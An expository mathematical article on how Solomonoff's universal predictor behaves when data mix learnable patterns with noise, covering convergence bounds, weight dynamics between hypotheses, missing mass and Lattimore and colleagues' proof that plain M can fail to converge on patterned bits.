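# Universal induction in noisy environments: where it fails, and what that means for learned predictors

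## Universal induction, its guarantee and the kinds of noise

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence when the process generating it is unknown. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. The method keeps every computable explanation that fits the data so far and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents it as a union of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the evidence and Occam's preference for the simplest. The theory's main theorem guarantees that the predictions approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Real data often contain a learnable pattern surrounded by material for which nobody can supply such a process,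 and the theorem does not apply in those cases.

### Predicting one bit at a time

In the standard setting, bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Restricting the data to bits loses little generality, because a computer can encode other finite data as bits.

A hypothesis about the source is a probability measure μ, which gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence starts with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any string is the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit continuations: μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). The predicted probability that bit b follows x is μ(b | x) = μ(xb) / μ(x). The measure for a fair coin gives every string of length n probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the predicted probability of either bit is always 1/2.

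Someone who does not know which hypothesis is true can average over many. A Bayesian mixture gives each hypothesis ν a positive weight w(ν), with the weights summing to at most one, and sets

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all the hypotheses ν.

Predicting with the ratio ξ(xb) / ξ(x) automatically shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave high probability to what happened. For example, a mixture might give weight 1/2 each to a fair coin and a source that emits only 1s. It assigns the string 111 a probability of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 and 1111 a probability of 1/32 + 1/2 = 17/32, so after three 1s it predicts another 1 with probability 17/18. A single 0 would eliminate the constant source, and the mixture would then give each later bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1.

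Log loss scores such predictions by taking minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three, and certainty in the right answer gives zero. Conditional probabilities multiply along the sequence, so the losses add up to −log ξ(x). Since ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least w(ν) · ν(x) for each ν, a property known as dominance. The mixture's regret, its total loss minus that of a rival hypothesis ν, is therefore at most log(1/w(ν)), which is one bit in the example. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it.

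### The universal predictor

A universal method would include every computable hypothesis in the mixture. Such a mixture exists because there are only countably many programs, but no program can compute it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam found the underlying obstacle, which is that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, appending a bit to which it gave probability 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor loses at least one bit per step on it forever, while a predictor that runs the sequence's own program loses nothing.

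Solomonoff and Levin's construction widens the class of hypotheses. A semimeasure satisfies only ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), so the two continuations of a string may sum to less than the string itself. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below, with estimates that only ever rise, though nobody reading them can tell how far they still have to go. A program can list all the semimeasures of this type, which it cannot do for the computable measures. The universal predictor M is their mixture:

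M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program for ν. A self-delimiting program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of the weights at or below one.

A second definition of M uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program and that writes output bits as it reads its input. If the input is a sequence of fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A given program of length k turns up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so each additional bit of program halves its contribution. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter read this agreement as a justification of Occam's razor, since coin flips favour no program of a given length and a preference for short descriptions emerges anyway. Sterkenburg is not persuaded. Other sources of randomness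 can replace the coin and yield the same class of predictors, and the proof of convergence needs only dominance, so he finds it unclear what simplicity contributes.

The coin-flip picture also explains why M is only a semimeasure. Some programs print a few bits and then halt, or loop forever without printing more. They count towards M(x) but towards neither continuation. Suppose that the programs whose output starts with 00 have a total weight of 1/4, made up as follows:

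| What the programs do after printing 00 | Weight | Share under M | Share after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| print 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| print 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| print nothing more | 1/16 | 1/4 | – |

The 1/4 in the last row is the missing mass, the probability that M gives to neither next bit. The normalised predictor discards it and rescales what remains:

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

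M has some missing mass after every string. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) reports that Solomonoff used and defended the normalised version, but most later researchers kept the plain M for technical convenience, because their theorems seldom depended on the choice.

Neither version's predictions are computable. M can be approximated from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates improve. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but nothing shows when they have settled. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who uses the method must therefore stop refining at some point and issue a forecast. If a computable rule fixes that point, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument against such predictors applies. If no computable rule fixes it, no one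 can carry out the method. Rathmanner and Hutter instead treat M as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate, though what the theory can teach about actual machine learning remains in dispute.

Normalised M can no longer be approximated from below, and Sterkenburg asks why one should not then mix over everything at that weaker level of computability. Lattimore and colleagues had already pointed out that the conditional probabilities of plain M are no easier to compute than those of normalised M, so normalising does not make prediction harder to compute.

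### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the guarantee for the normalised predictor. Let a self-delimiting program of length k compute a probability measure P, and let P generate an infinite sequence ω. At each position n, compare the true probability of a 0, given the bits so far, with the predicted one. Then

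E Σ (P(0 | past) − M(0 | past))² ≤ (k/2) ln 2 + constant,

where the sum runs over all positions and E is the average over sequences generated by P. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so with probability 1 the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

For a program of 1,000 bits, the main term is about 347. Each position where the prediction is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so, ignoring the constant, the expected number of such positions in the whole infinite sequence is below 35,000. The guarantee is stronger for a fully determined sequence, because the probabilities that M gives to the wrong bit, not their squares, sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

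The proof starts from dominance, which limits the expected excess of M's log loss over P's to k ln 2 plus a constant, in natural logarithms, however long the sequence is. This excess is the sum of one contribution per position. Because P generates the data, no predictor can have a lower expected log loss than P, so each contribution is zero or positive on average. Pinsker's inequality then shows that each contribution is on average at least twice the squared error, which gives the factor 1/2. The requirement that contributions be nonnegative on average matters for noise because it fails on a sequence that P did not generate. M may then do better than P at some positions and worse at others, so a bound on the total excess does not determine how the loss is distributed across positions.

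The constant depends on the choice of universal machine, and Sterkenburg observes that for a given sequence the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large. A figure such as 1,000 bits is therefore meaningful only for a specified machine.

The larger condition is that a single computable distribution generates the whole sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a very weak assumption because every known physical system is computable. Sterkenburg considers it an inductive assumption like any other, and one that is hard to evaluate. Rathmanner and Hutter also show that the condition can be relaxed somewhat. If a coin's bias is an incomputable number, Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n tosses, is still easy to compute and learns the bias. M's total log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so M learns the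 bias too. This argument requires a computable predictor that performs well on the entire sequence, so it does not apply when no computable predictor performs well on part of the data.

### Lawful noise and unrestricted bits

"Noise" can refer to either lawful noise or unrestricted bits. Lawful noise consists of unpredictable bits from a computable probability distribution, such as flips of a fair coin or of one that lands heads nine times in ten. Solomonoff's theorem covers both examples unchanged, because a short program can compute the probabilities even though no program can foresee the outcomes. With unrestricted bits, nothing is assumed about the sequence. It might record which computer programs eventually halt, which no program can compute. An adversary who knows M could also choose the bits to make M's predictions as bad as possible.

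The simplest test case comes from Lattimore and colleagues, who were answering a question that Hutter had first posed in 2004. Every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits are free:

11 00 00 11 00 11 11 00 …

They remark that any child would soon predict the even bits. In general, they describe a pattern by a computable function that reads the past bits and either predicts 0, predicts 1 or abstains. Every prediction it makes must be correct. The positions where it predicts are the patterned positions. For the repeated-bits sequence, the function predicts a repeat of the last bit after reading an odd number of bits, and abstains otherwise.

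Suppose first that the odd bits are coin flips. Then one computable measure describes the entire sequence. It assigns probability 1/2 to each value at odd positions and probability 1 to the correct value at even positions. A very short program computes this measure, and the theorem implies that M's predictions converge to the same probabilities.

If the odd bits are unrestricted, the regret bound still holds against the same measure. Over n pairs that measure loses exactly n bits, one for each odd position, so M loses at most n bits plus a constant. But this bounds only the total loss. If the odd bits follow some regularity that M picks up, M loses less than one bit on each of them, and the bound allows it to lose the difference on the even bits. The bound doesn't determine whether such losses can go on forever. Lattimore and colleagues proved that on some sequences of this form the plain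 M never converges to certainty on the even bits, whereas the normalised predictor always does.

Two further properties of noise affect how hard a pattern is to learn. Noise is detectable if a computable rule can identify its positions or its frequency from past data. The free bits in the repeated-bits sequence are detectable because counting locates them, even though their values obey no law. Noise is undetectable if, for example, an adversary overwrites patterned bits at times that no computable rule can identify and at no stable rate. Noise density is the number of noise bits per patterned bit. It is 1 for repeated bits, 9 if only every tenth bit follows a rule, and can grow without limit if patterned positions become steadily rarer.

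### Classification as sequence prediction

The repeated-bits sequence may look like a mathematician's toy, but a common learning task has the same structure. In online classification, a learner receives an input, predicts its label, sees the right label and moves on to the next input. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of images of written characters, each followed by the code of the character that it shows. Writing inputs and labels one after another turns the task into the prediction of a single sequence:

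x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ x₃ y₃ …

If the encoding of each input marks where it ends, a computable rule can locate the start of each label. The labels then occupy the patterned positions, and the inputs, which the learner does not need to predict, take the place of the free odd bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter concluded from this translation that classification needs no separate treatment in theory, given how well Solomonoff's method performs on sequences. The translation is sound, but the guarantee requires a computable distribution over the inputs as well as a rule for the labels, and there may be no reason to expect such a distribution. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, allows for an adversary who selects the inputs while a computable rule fixes every label. She calls such a rule an incomplete model, which determines some features of the data and is compatible with many distributions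 over the rest.

Solomonoff's theorem can give an error bound too large to be useful, even when the inputs are well behaved. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine training a classifier to tell black-and-white films from colour films, given the video files. The rule should be fairly easy to learn. But with a one-gigabyte file, eight billion input bits precede a single label bit, and the k in the theorem is the length of a program for the whole process, films included. Any realistic distribution over films would probably be very complex, and they add that it is not even clear what "realistic" would mean here. The error bound would therefore grow with the complexity of the distribution over films, even though the learner needs to predict only the labels, and there would be no bound if the films followed no computable distribution.

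## How noise changes the weights of competing hypotheses

Every bit that arrives changes the weights in a Bayesian mixture, including the bits that nobody needs to predict. The weight of a hypothesis about the colour of films, for example, depends mostly on how well it predicts the video data, which make up nearly all the bits. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, writes the update after each bit b as

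new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(b | past) / ξ(b | past).

The divisor cancels in the ratio of two hypotheses' weights, so observing b multiplies that ratio by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to b. Each bit by which one hypothesis's log loss is lower than the other's doubles its relative weight. A noise bit leaves the ratio unchanged if both hypotheses assigned it the same probability, but if their probabilities differ, enough noise can affect the ratio more than all the other data.

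### Whether the predictor memorises noise

Under the coin-flip definition of M, each program prints one definite sequence, and a single wrong bit eliminates it. After a long run of random data, it seems that only programs containing the data would remain. In the online discussion *Solomonoff induction on a random string*, the questioner objects that after a terabyte of random data, the best hypothesis would be a program about a terabyte long, even though a ten-byte instruction to pick bits at random would describe the data better.

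The shortest program that fits random data is usually not much shorter than the data itself, because most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. But M predicts by adding up the weights of all the programs that fit the data, not just the shortest, and for random data there are a great many of them.

One reply in the discussion uses a die. Throw it repeatedly and record a 0 for a one and a 1 for anything else, so that the two outcomes have probabilities 1/6 and 5/6. Arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives shorter codes to likelier strings, can store the results in an average of

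(1/6) log₂ 6 + (5/6) log₂ (6/5) ≈ 0.65 bits per throw.

After 1,000 throws, a typical surviving program therefore consists of a short decoder followed by about 650 bits of compressed results. Its weight is below 2⁻⁶⁵⁰, but the prediction depends only on how the total weight divides between the two possible next results. A 1 adds about 0.26 bits to the compressed results, and a 0 adds about 2.58. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the continuations with a 1 have five times the total weight of those with a 0. The predicted probability of a 1 is 5/6, which is the correct value.

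The same calculation works for the whole string. If we feed the decoder fair coin flips, its output has the same distribution as the throws of the die. For a decoder of c bits, the programs that start with it and go on to print x therefore have a total weight of 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the die produces x. The hypothesis "random, with a 1 five times in six" contributes the same amount to a mixture if its weight is 2⁻ᶜ. Together, the long programs are equivalent to one short hypothesis about the data's distribution, even though each looks like a memorised copy of the data.

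A fair coin corresponds to an even simpler program, which copies its input to its output. It needs 1,000 bits of input to print the results of 1,000 throws, 350 more than the decoder. If the decoder is 100 bits longer than the copying program, the decoder's total weight overtakes the copying program's after about 286 throws on average. On a terabyte of fair coin flips, the copying program keeps the larger weight, which is split equally between 0 and 1 as the next bit, so M's prediction stays close to 1/2.

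This illustrates the agreement between the two definitions of M. For noisy data, the number of encodings matters as much as their length. *Predictability and Randomness* (2024), which proves the equivalence in a general form, describes Solomonoff's approach as favouring sequences with "short and/or numerous encodings".

A participant in *Solomonoff induction on a random string* points out that the equivalence holds for predictions but not for implementations. Someone who searched for the single best program and followed it would end up with a terabyte of stored noise and an unjustifiably confident guess about the next bit.

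The reply also depends on letting programs read and print indefinitely. Another participant considers programs that print a finite string and halt, in a language where most ways of extending a program just add zeros to the end of its output. He argues that the predicted probability of a 1 would then drift from 5/6 towards 0, though he later concedes that this method probably violates an assumption of the convergence proof. Halting programs are a problem in any language, because the shortest ones for x0 and x1 differ in length by at most a constant, whatever x is, a standard result that Lattimore and colleagues list. The total weights of the halting programs for the two strings therefore stay within a constant factor of each other, and a predictor based on these weights could never approach certainty, even on a sequence of 1s. M avoids the problem because a program that prints 1s forever counts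 towards every initial segment of its output.

### How noise slows learning

Lawful noise delays M in finding the right probabilities but does not prevent it from doing so. In a noiseless sequence, a wrong deterministic hypothesis is eliminated at its first error, whereas a wrong hypothesis about a die loses weight slowly. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 5/6 and a rival hypothesis puts it at 4/5. The rival's average log loss is only about 0.005 bits per throw higher, so it takes around 1,900 throws to shift the odds against it by a factor of 1,000.

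If the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, some rival hypotheses are always too close to the true one to reject. The data from n throws determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so roughly its first ½ log₂ n binary digits matter, or about ten digits for a million throws. Hutter shows that the mixture's expected excess log loss also grows as ½ log₂ n for each unknown parameter, if the probabilities vary smoothly with that parameter.

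The delay can cost more when each prediction leads to a decision. In a second paper, Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, supposes that the predictor takes an action before each symbol and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the action is a guess, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1. Let L(μ) be the expected total loss of someone who knows the true distribution μ and always takes the best action. This loss is unavoidable. If L(ξ) is the expected total loss of someone who acts on the mixture instead, then

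L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ 2D + 2√(L(μ) · D).

Here D is the mixture's expected excess log loss, measured in natural logarithms, and it is at most ln(1/w(μ)). With Solomonoff's weights, this limit is K(μ) ln 2, or about 693 for a distribution whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. The table applies the bound to such a distribution, first without noise and then with noise that makes even the best guess wrong one time in six.

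| Number of guesses | Unavoidable errors | Bound on additional errors | Additional errors as a share of unavoidable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number, no noise | 0 | 1,386 | – |
| 1 million | 167,000 | 22,900 | 14% |
| 100 million | 16.7 million | 216,000 | 1.3% |

Without noise, the actual number of errors is at most 1,000. The mixture guesses wrong only when it gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so each error adds at least one bit of log loss, and the total log loss over the whole sequence is at most 1,000 bits. With noise, the additional errors become a vanishing share of the total, but the bound allows their number to grow without limit.

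The square root comes from having to choose an action. The total excess log loss never exceeds ln(1/w(μ)), however noisy the data. Suppose a 1 has a true probability of 0.51 and the mixture assigns it 0.49. The expected excess log loss is only about 0.001 bits, but the mixture predicts 0 instead of 1, which raises the chance of an error by 0.02. For small discrepancies, the excess log loss depends on the square of the discrepancy, while the increase in error rate depends on the discrepancy itself. A limited amount of excess log loss can therefore be spread over a very long sequence and still affect many guesses.

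Hutter constructed a case in which this happens. At each of n positions, one of the two bits is slightly more probable, with probability (1 + ε)/2. The class contains a hypothesis for each of the 2ⁿ possible lists of favoured bits, all with equal weight. Earlier bits give no information about which bit is favoured next, so the mixture gives each bit probability 1/2 at every position. If it breaks these ties with a fixed guess, then on the worst list it makes εn more errors than a predictor that knows the list, which equals a slightly sharper version of the bound. For every other deterministic predictor, there is a list on which it makes at least half as many additional errors. So no improvement is possible without further assumptions about the loss or the source.

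Such assumptions often hold. If the true probability of a 1 always stays at least ε away from 1/2, the number of additional errors never exceeds ln(1/w(μ))/ε², however long the sequence. Noise therefore does the most damage to decisions when it leaves the odds nearly even. For probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6, ε is 1/3, and the limit for a 1,000-bit distribution is about 6,240, far below the 22,900 in the table.

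Hutter also calculates how long noise might delay a profit in a game of chance. A dealer has two dice, one with four white and two black faces and the other with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a deterministic rule. The player stakes $3 on a colour and receives $5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule wins two rounds in three and makes an average of 33 cents per round. A player who uses the universal weights instead will have a positive expected profit after at most about 229 × K rounds, where K is the number of bits in the shortest program for the dealer's behaviour. For K = 20, that is about 4,600 rounds.

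Hutter's intuitive explanation is that the profit is a weak signal in strong noise. Possible outcomes span $5, which is 15 times the average profit, and detecting a signal 15 times smaller than the noise takes on the order of 15² = 225 repetitions. The player needs that many for each bit of the dealer's rule. Hutter says the weakest part of this explanation is treating the average profit as the size of the signal. The bound does not depend on this assumption, and the true delay may be shorter.

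### When a correct rule loses to a fair coin

These bounds assume that the class contains the true distribution. They give no guarantee for a hypothesis that has the right rule for the patterned positions but the wrong probabilities for the noise. The arithmetic in the following illustration does not come from a published source.

Take the repeated-bits sequence and suppose that the odd bits are fair coin flips. Hypothesis A predicts with confidence 0.99 that each even bit copies the bit before it, but it wrongly gives each odd bit a probability of 0.9 of being a 1. Hypothesis B treats every bit as a fair coin flip. On a patterned bit, A's advantage over B is

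log₂(0.99 / 0.5) ≈ 0.985 bits.

On a noise bit, A does slightly better than B when a 1 comes up and much worse when a 0 does. Its average advantage is

½ log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −0.737 bits.

With one noise bit per copied bit, A gains about a quarter of a bit on B per pair and eventually dominates. Adding more noise bits before each copied bit reduces this gain, and the two hypotheses break even at 0.985 / 0.737, or about 1.34, noise bits per copied bit. Above that density, the mixture favours B, even though the copying rule that B lacks never fails. The next table shows the average result for a mixture that starts with weight 1/2 on each hypothesis.

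| Noise bits per patterned bit | A's lead over B after 100 patterned bits | Probability that the mixture then gives to the correct patterned bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 bits | 0.99 |
| 2 | −49 bits | 0.50 |
| 9 | −565 bits | 0.50 |

A lead of −49 bits means B has more than 10¹⁴ times A's weight. The patterned bits give the same evidence in each row, and only the amount of noise differs. A film classifier could fail in the same way. A hypothesis that labels every film correctly but models video badly would end up with less weight than one that models video well but contains no information about colour.

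This is compatible with the regret bound, under which the mixture's total log loss exceeds B's by at most one bit. When the noise is dense, B has a lower total loss than A. But A combines a good rule with a bad account of the noise, and the mixture gives the whole hypothesis a single weight.

A third hypothesis, C, solves the problem by copying with confidence 0.99 and treating the noise bits as fair. C gains 0.985 bits on B at each patterned bit and loses nothing on the noise, so the noise density no longer matters. Even if C starts with a weight a million times smaller than B's, a disadvantage of about 20 bits, it overtakes B after 21 patterned bits.

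M's class contains C and many similar combinations. Given a computable distribution that ignores a rule, we can build a corrected copy that uses the same probabilities for the noise and follows the rule at the patterned positions. The copy's program is longer by roughly the length of the rule. If the original distribution gives each patterned bit a probability of 1/2, a copy whose program is k bits longer matches the original's weight after k patterned bits, regardless of how much noise lies between them.

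Hutter shows that his bounds still hold when the class does not contain the true distribution exactly, provided it contains a hypothesis whose total expected log loss never exceeds that of the true distribution by more than some constant c. The bound on D then rises by c. Hypothesis A does not meet this condition, because its excess loss grows by 0.737 bits with every noise bit.

### Low total loss and poor predictions at chosen positions

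In the example with A and B, the failure comes from a badly calibrated hypothesis. It can also occur when every hypothesis that contains the rule is fully accurate about it. Consider a mixture of two hypotheses, each with weight 1/2:

- E: every even bit is 0, and the odd bits are fair coin flips.
- O: every odd bit is 0, and the even bits are fair coin flips.

Suppose the actual sequence is all 0s. Then every even bit is 0, and half the initial weight is on a hypothesis that is certain of this, so one might expect the mixture to become certain too.

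Before the first even bit, the mixture has seen a single 0 at an odd position. O was sure of this bit and E gave it a probability of 1/2, so O now has weight 2/3 and E has 1/3. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

When the 0 arrives, E recovers the factor of two that it lost, and the weights return to 1/2 each. At the next odd bit, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 3/4, and afterward O again has the larger weight. This cycle repeats forever, so the mixture never gives the correct even bit a probability higher than 2/3. Both hypotheses are proper probability measures, and the mixture's probabilities for the next bit always sum to one, so missing mass plays no part in this.

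The total loss does not reveal the problem. The mixture loses log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits at each odd position and log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits at each even one, for a total of one bit per pair. E also loses one bit per pair, all of it at the odd position. The mixture's regret relative to E is therefore zero after every complete pair, even though the mixture, unlike E, is uncertain of the even bits. Relative to E, the mixture saves 0.585 bits at each odd position because of O and loses the same amount at each even one.

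Solomonoff's theorem does not rule this out, because it allows exceptions of probability zero, and a sequence in which every coin flip comes up 0 has probability zero under E. If E generated the data, a 1 would almost certainly turn up at some odd position. That would eliminate O, and the mixture would predict every later even bit with certainty. But when nothing restricts the odd bits, we have no reason to treat a sequence with only 0s at odd positions as improbable.

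When a distribution in the class generates the data, the mixture cannot on average predict better than that distribution at any position. Low regret therefore ensures good predictions at chosen positions as well.

Dense noise can hide a predictor's losses at the patterned positions. If 99 fair noise bits come before each patterned bit, a predictor that follows the rule has an average log loss of 0.99 bits, and one that ignores it has an average of 1. If 56 per cent of the noise bits are 1s, a predictor that has learned this frequency but not the rule loses about 0.01 bits less on each noise bit than one that treats the noise as fair. Over 99 noise bits, the difference is about one bit, which offsets its loss at the patterned position. Its total loss is then about the same as that of a predictor that follows the rule but treats the noise as fair, although it predicts the patterned bits no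 better than chance.

Guarantees that hold for every sequence, whatever its source, also limit only the total loss, so a method can satisfy them while predicting badly at the few positions that matter. Hutter compares his results with guarantees of this kind for methods that combine the advice of a finite set of experts. Those loss bounds also contain a square root, with the loss of the best expert in place of the unavoidable loss.

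Hutter describes two ways to predict only some of the symbols in a sequence. One is to keep the mixture as it is and assign zero loss to the other symbols, which he considers satisfactory as long as those symbols come from a probability distribution. His preferred alternative is to change the hypotheses so that each assigns probabilities only to the symbols of interest, given the others. The noise then appears only as a condition, and the weights change only at the chosen positions. Hypothesis A would beat B at any noise density, because its false model of the odd bits would no longer lower its weight. The bounds hold for every individual sequence of conditions, provided that the symbols of interest follow one of the conditional hypotheses. This approach requires knowing in advance which positions matter. Specialists, each of which determines when it predicts, relax that requirement.

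One can also enlarge the class without changing what the existing hypotheses describe. In the example of the 0s, adding the hypothesis "every bit is 0" is enough. It has no loss, while E and O each lose one bit per pair, so even with an initial weight of one in a million it overtakes each of them after about 20 pairs. This fix works only for that sequence. A more general solution is to add a corrected copy of the mixture, which predicts every noise bit exactly as the mixture does and every patterned bit according to the rule.

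To see why this works, suppose that the mixture ξ contains its own corrected copy ξ′ with weight w. By dominance, the total log loss of ξ exceeds that of ξ′ by at most log₂(1/w). The two make identical predictions on the noise, so their losses there cancel, whatever the noise bits are. On the patterned bits ξ′ loses nothing. Hence

total log loss of ξ at the patterned positions ≤ log₂(1/w).

With w = 2⁻²⁰, the mixture can lose at most 20 bits at the patterned positions over the infinite sequence. It can no longer offset those losses by predicting the noise better, because ξ′ predicts the noise equally well.

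A mixture that contains a modified version of itself is hard to construct. Kusum builds one with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that may themselves consult it. Her rules place computable lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1. To predict a bit exactly, a rule sets both limits to 0 or both to 1; to abstain, it sets the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to 1. She adjusts the predictor's forecasts to fit within the limits and shows that the adjusted forecaster belongs to the mixture's class. This gives a bound on the predictor's expected total squared error that depends on the description of the limits and not on how the remaining bits arise.

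This argument does not work for M. Its corrected copy would use M's own predictions on the noise bits. A program cannot in general approximate those predictions from below, so the copy need not belong to M's class. The argument therefore does not rule out the failure that Lattimore and colleagues proved for the plain M.

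## Sequences on which the universal predictor does not converge

M's class need not contain a corrected copy of M, so nothing so far guarantees that the plain M becomes certain of the bits that a rule determines. Lattimore and colleagues proved that it can fail to, by constructing a repeated-bits sequence whose free bits repeatedly bring M to points in the sequence where it assigns much of its probability to neither next bit. M can also fail on sequences with no pattern. Its predictions for the flips of a fair coin should converge to a probability of 1/2 for each bit, but they do not converge on certain sequences that pass every effective test of randomness.

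### A string with almost no continuation

The proof of the first failure starts by constructing a string z without using any pattern. After z, M gives very little probability to either 0 or 1 as the next bit, so nearly all of its probability at that point is missing mass.

For a fixed number n, the procedure starts with the empty string and approximates M from below until the estimate for one of the string's two one-bit extensions exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. It then appends the other bit and repeats the process with the longer string.

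Each step of the procedure leaves behind a branch with weight greater than 2⁻ⁿ. These branches do not overlap and their total weight is at most 1, so the procedure takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps. When it stops at a string z, M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2⁻ⁿ, so their sum is at most 2^(1−n).

The weight of z itself is much larger. The procedure never takes back a bit, so a program that contains n can run it and print each bit as soon as it is chosen. Such a program needs about K(n) bits, the length of the shortest program for the number n, and M(z) is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Dividing one bound by the other gives

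M(0 | z) + M(1 | z) ≤ constant × 2^(1−n+K(n)).

About 2 log₂ n bits are enough to encode n, so K(n) grows far more slowly than n and the bound falls to zero. The table shows how quickly it falls if we ignore constant factors and take K(n) to be 2 log₂ n.

| n | Weight of z, at least | Combined weight of z0 and z1, at most | Total probability of the next bit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/512 | 0.2 |
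| 20 | 1/400 | 1/524,288 | 0.0008 |
| 30 | 1/900 | 1/537 million | 0.000002 |

The program that prints z contributes to the missing mass. After printing the last bit, it keeps checking the estimates for another crossing, never finds one, and prints nothing more. For large n, no program of similar length can detect that there are no more crossings. If one could, it could also print z followed by a 0, which would give z0 a weight of about 2^(−K(n)), far above the limit of 2⁻ⁿ.

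### From one string to a repeated-bits sequence

The theorem needs M to fail infinitely often on a single sequence, so Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings end to end. The bits that come before a block can change what M predicts after it, but only by a limited factor. Given a program that prints xy, a longer program that also contains the length of x can delete x and print only y. In the other direction, a program for x followed by a program for y prints xy. Comparing the weights of these programs shows that placing x in front of y can raise M's probability for the next bit by a factor of at most

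constant × 2^(K(length of x) + K(x)).

This factor may be enormous, but it depends only on x, so a large enough n for the next block outweighs it. Lattimore and colleagues choose the blocks so that after the m-th block, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to at most a constant times 2⁻ᵐ. The missing mass at the ends of successive blocks therefore approaches 1.

Writing each bit of the resulting sequence ω twice gives a repeated-bits sequence whose odd-numbered bits are ω. If ω begins 0110, the doubled sequence begins 00 11 11 00. We still have to determine what M predicts for the second copy of a bit once the first has appeared.

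The answer uses two translations of programs. The first turns any program that prints part of ω into one that prints the doubled version but withholds the second copy of each bit until the original program prints another bit. If the original prints 011 and then nothing, the translated program prints 00 11 1 and then nothing, so it stops just before a bit that the rule determines. The translation adds a fixed number of bits to each program, which reduces its weight by a constant factor. The second translation deletes every second copy, so a string's doubled version has at most a constant times the weight of the original. Together they imply that the missing mass just before a second copy is at least c times the missing mass after the corresponding bit of ω, for some positive constant c.

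The missing mass on ω approaches 1 at the ends of the blocks. The probability that M assigns to the correct even bit is therefore below 1 − c/2 at the end of every sufficiently late block, so it cannot converge to 1.

The proof guarantees only one failure in each late block, which can have almost 2ⁿ bits, so it does not show that M is often uncertain about the even bits. But each failure adds at least a fixed amount to M's log loss, so the total loss on the even bits is infinite. M's total loss is still at most about one bit per pair, so M must make up for its losses on the even bits by predicting the odd bits better than chance. It can do so because a program of about K(n) bits prints a whole block.

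### What the failure leaves intact

M does not assign the missing probability to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues remark that on their sequence M's probability for the correct even bit stays above some positive constant. They omit the proof, but the result follows from a third translation, which prints both copies of a bit at once. By this translation, the doubled string with the second copy has at least a constant fraction of the weight of the corresponding part of ω. That part in turn has at least a constant fraction of the weight of the doubled string without the second copy.

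The probability M gives to the wrong bit tends to zero, because the normalised predictor converges on every patterned position. At the end of a late block, M might give 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to neither. Normalising raises the correct bit's probability to 0.998. The failure therefore matters only to someone who needs the probability itself, since guessing the bit M rates likelier eventually produces no more mistakes on the even bits. The mixture of hypotheses E and O failed more seriously, because it gave the missing third of its probability to the wrong bit, and normalising would have changed nothing.

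Bauwens and Kuznetsov have a reservation about the theorem's scope. Lattimore and colleagues define M through a universal machine, while Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow M to be any maximal lower-semicomputable semimeasure, meaning one that is at least a constant times every other. They think the failure also occurs for some of these semimeasures but not all.

They give no argument for this. The following short argument, which is not from a published source, supports the claim that some maximal semimeasures escape. We modify M on repeated-bits strings. As soon as a program has printed the first copy of a bit, we also credit its weight to the string with the second copy. If the program later prints the opposite bit, we credit its weight there as well. A program can break the pattern for the first time only once, so no weight counts more than twice. Halving everything then gives a semimeasure that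 is at least half of M everywhere and therefore maximal. It has no missing mass at the even bits, so its plain predictions there equal its normalised ones, which converge.

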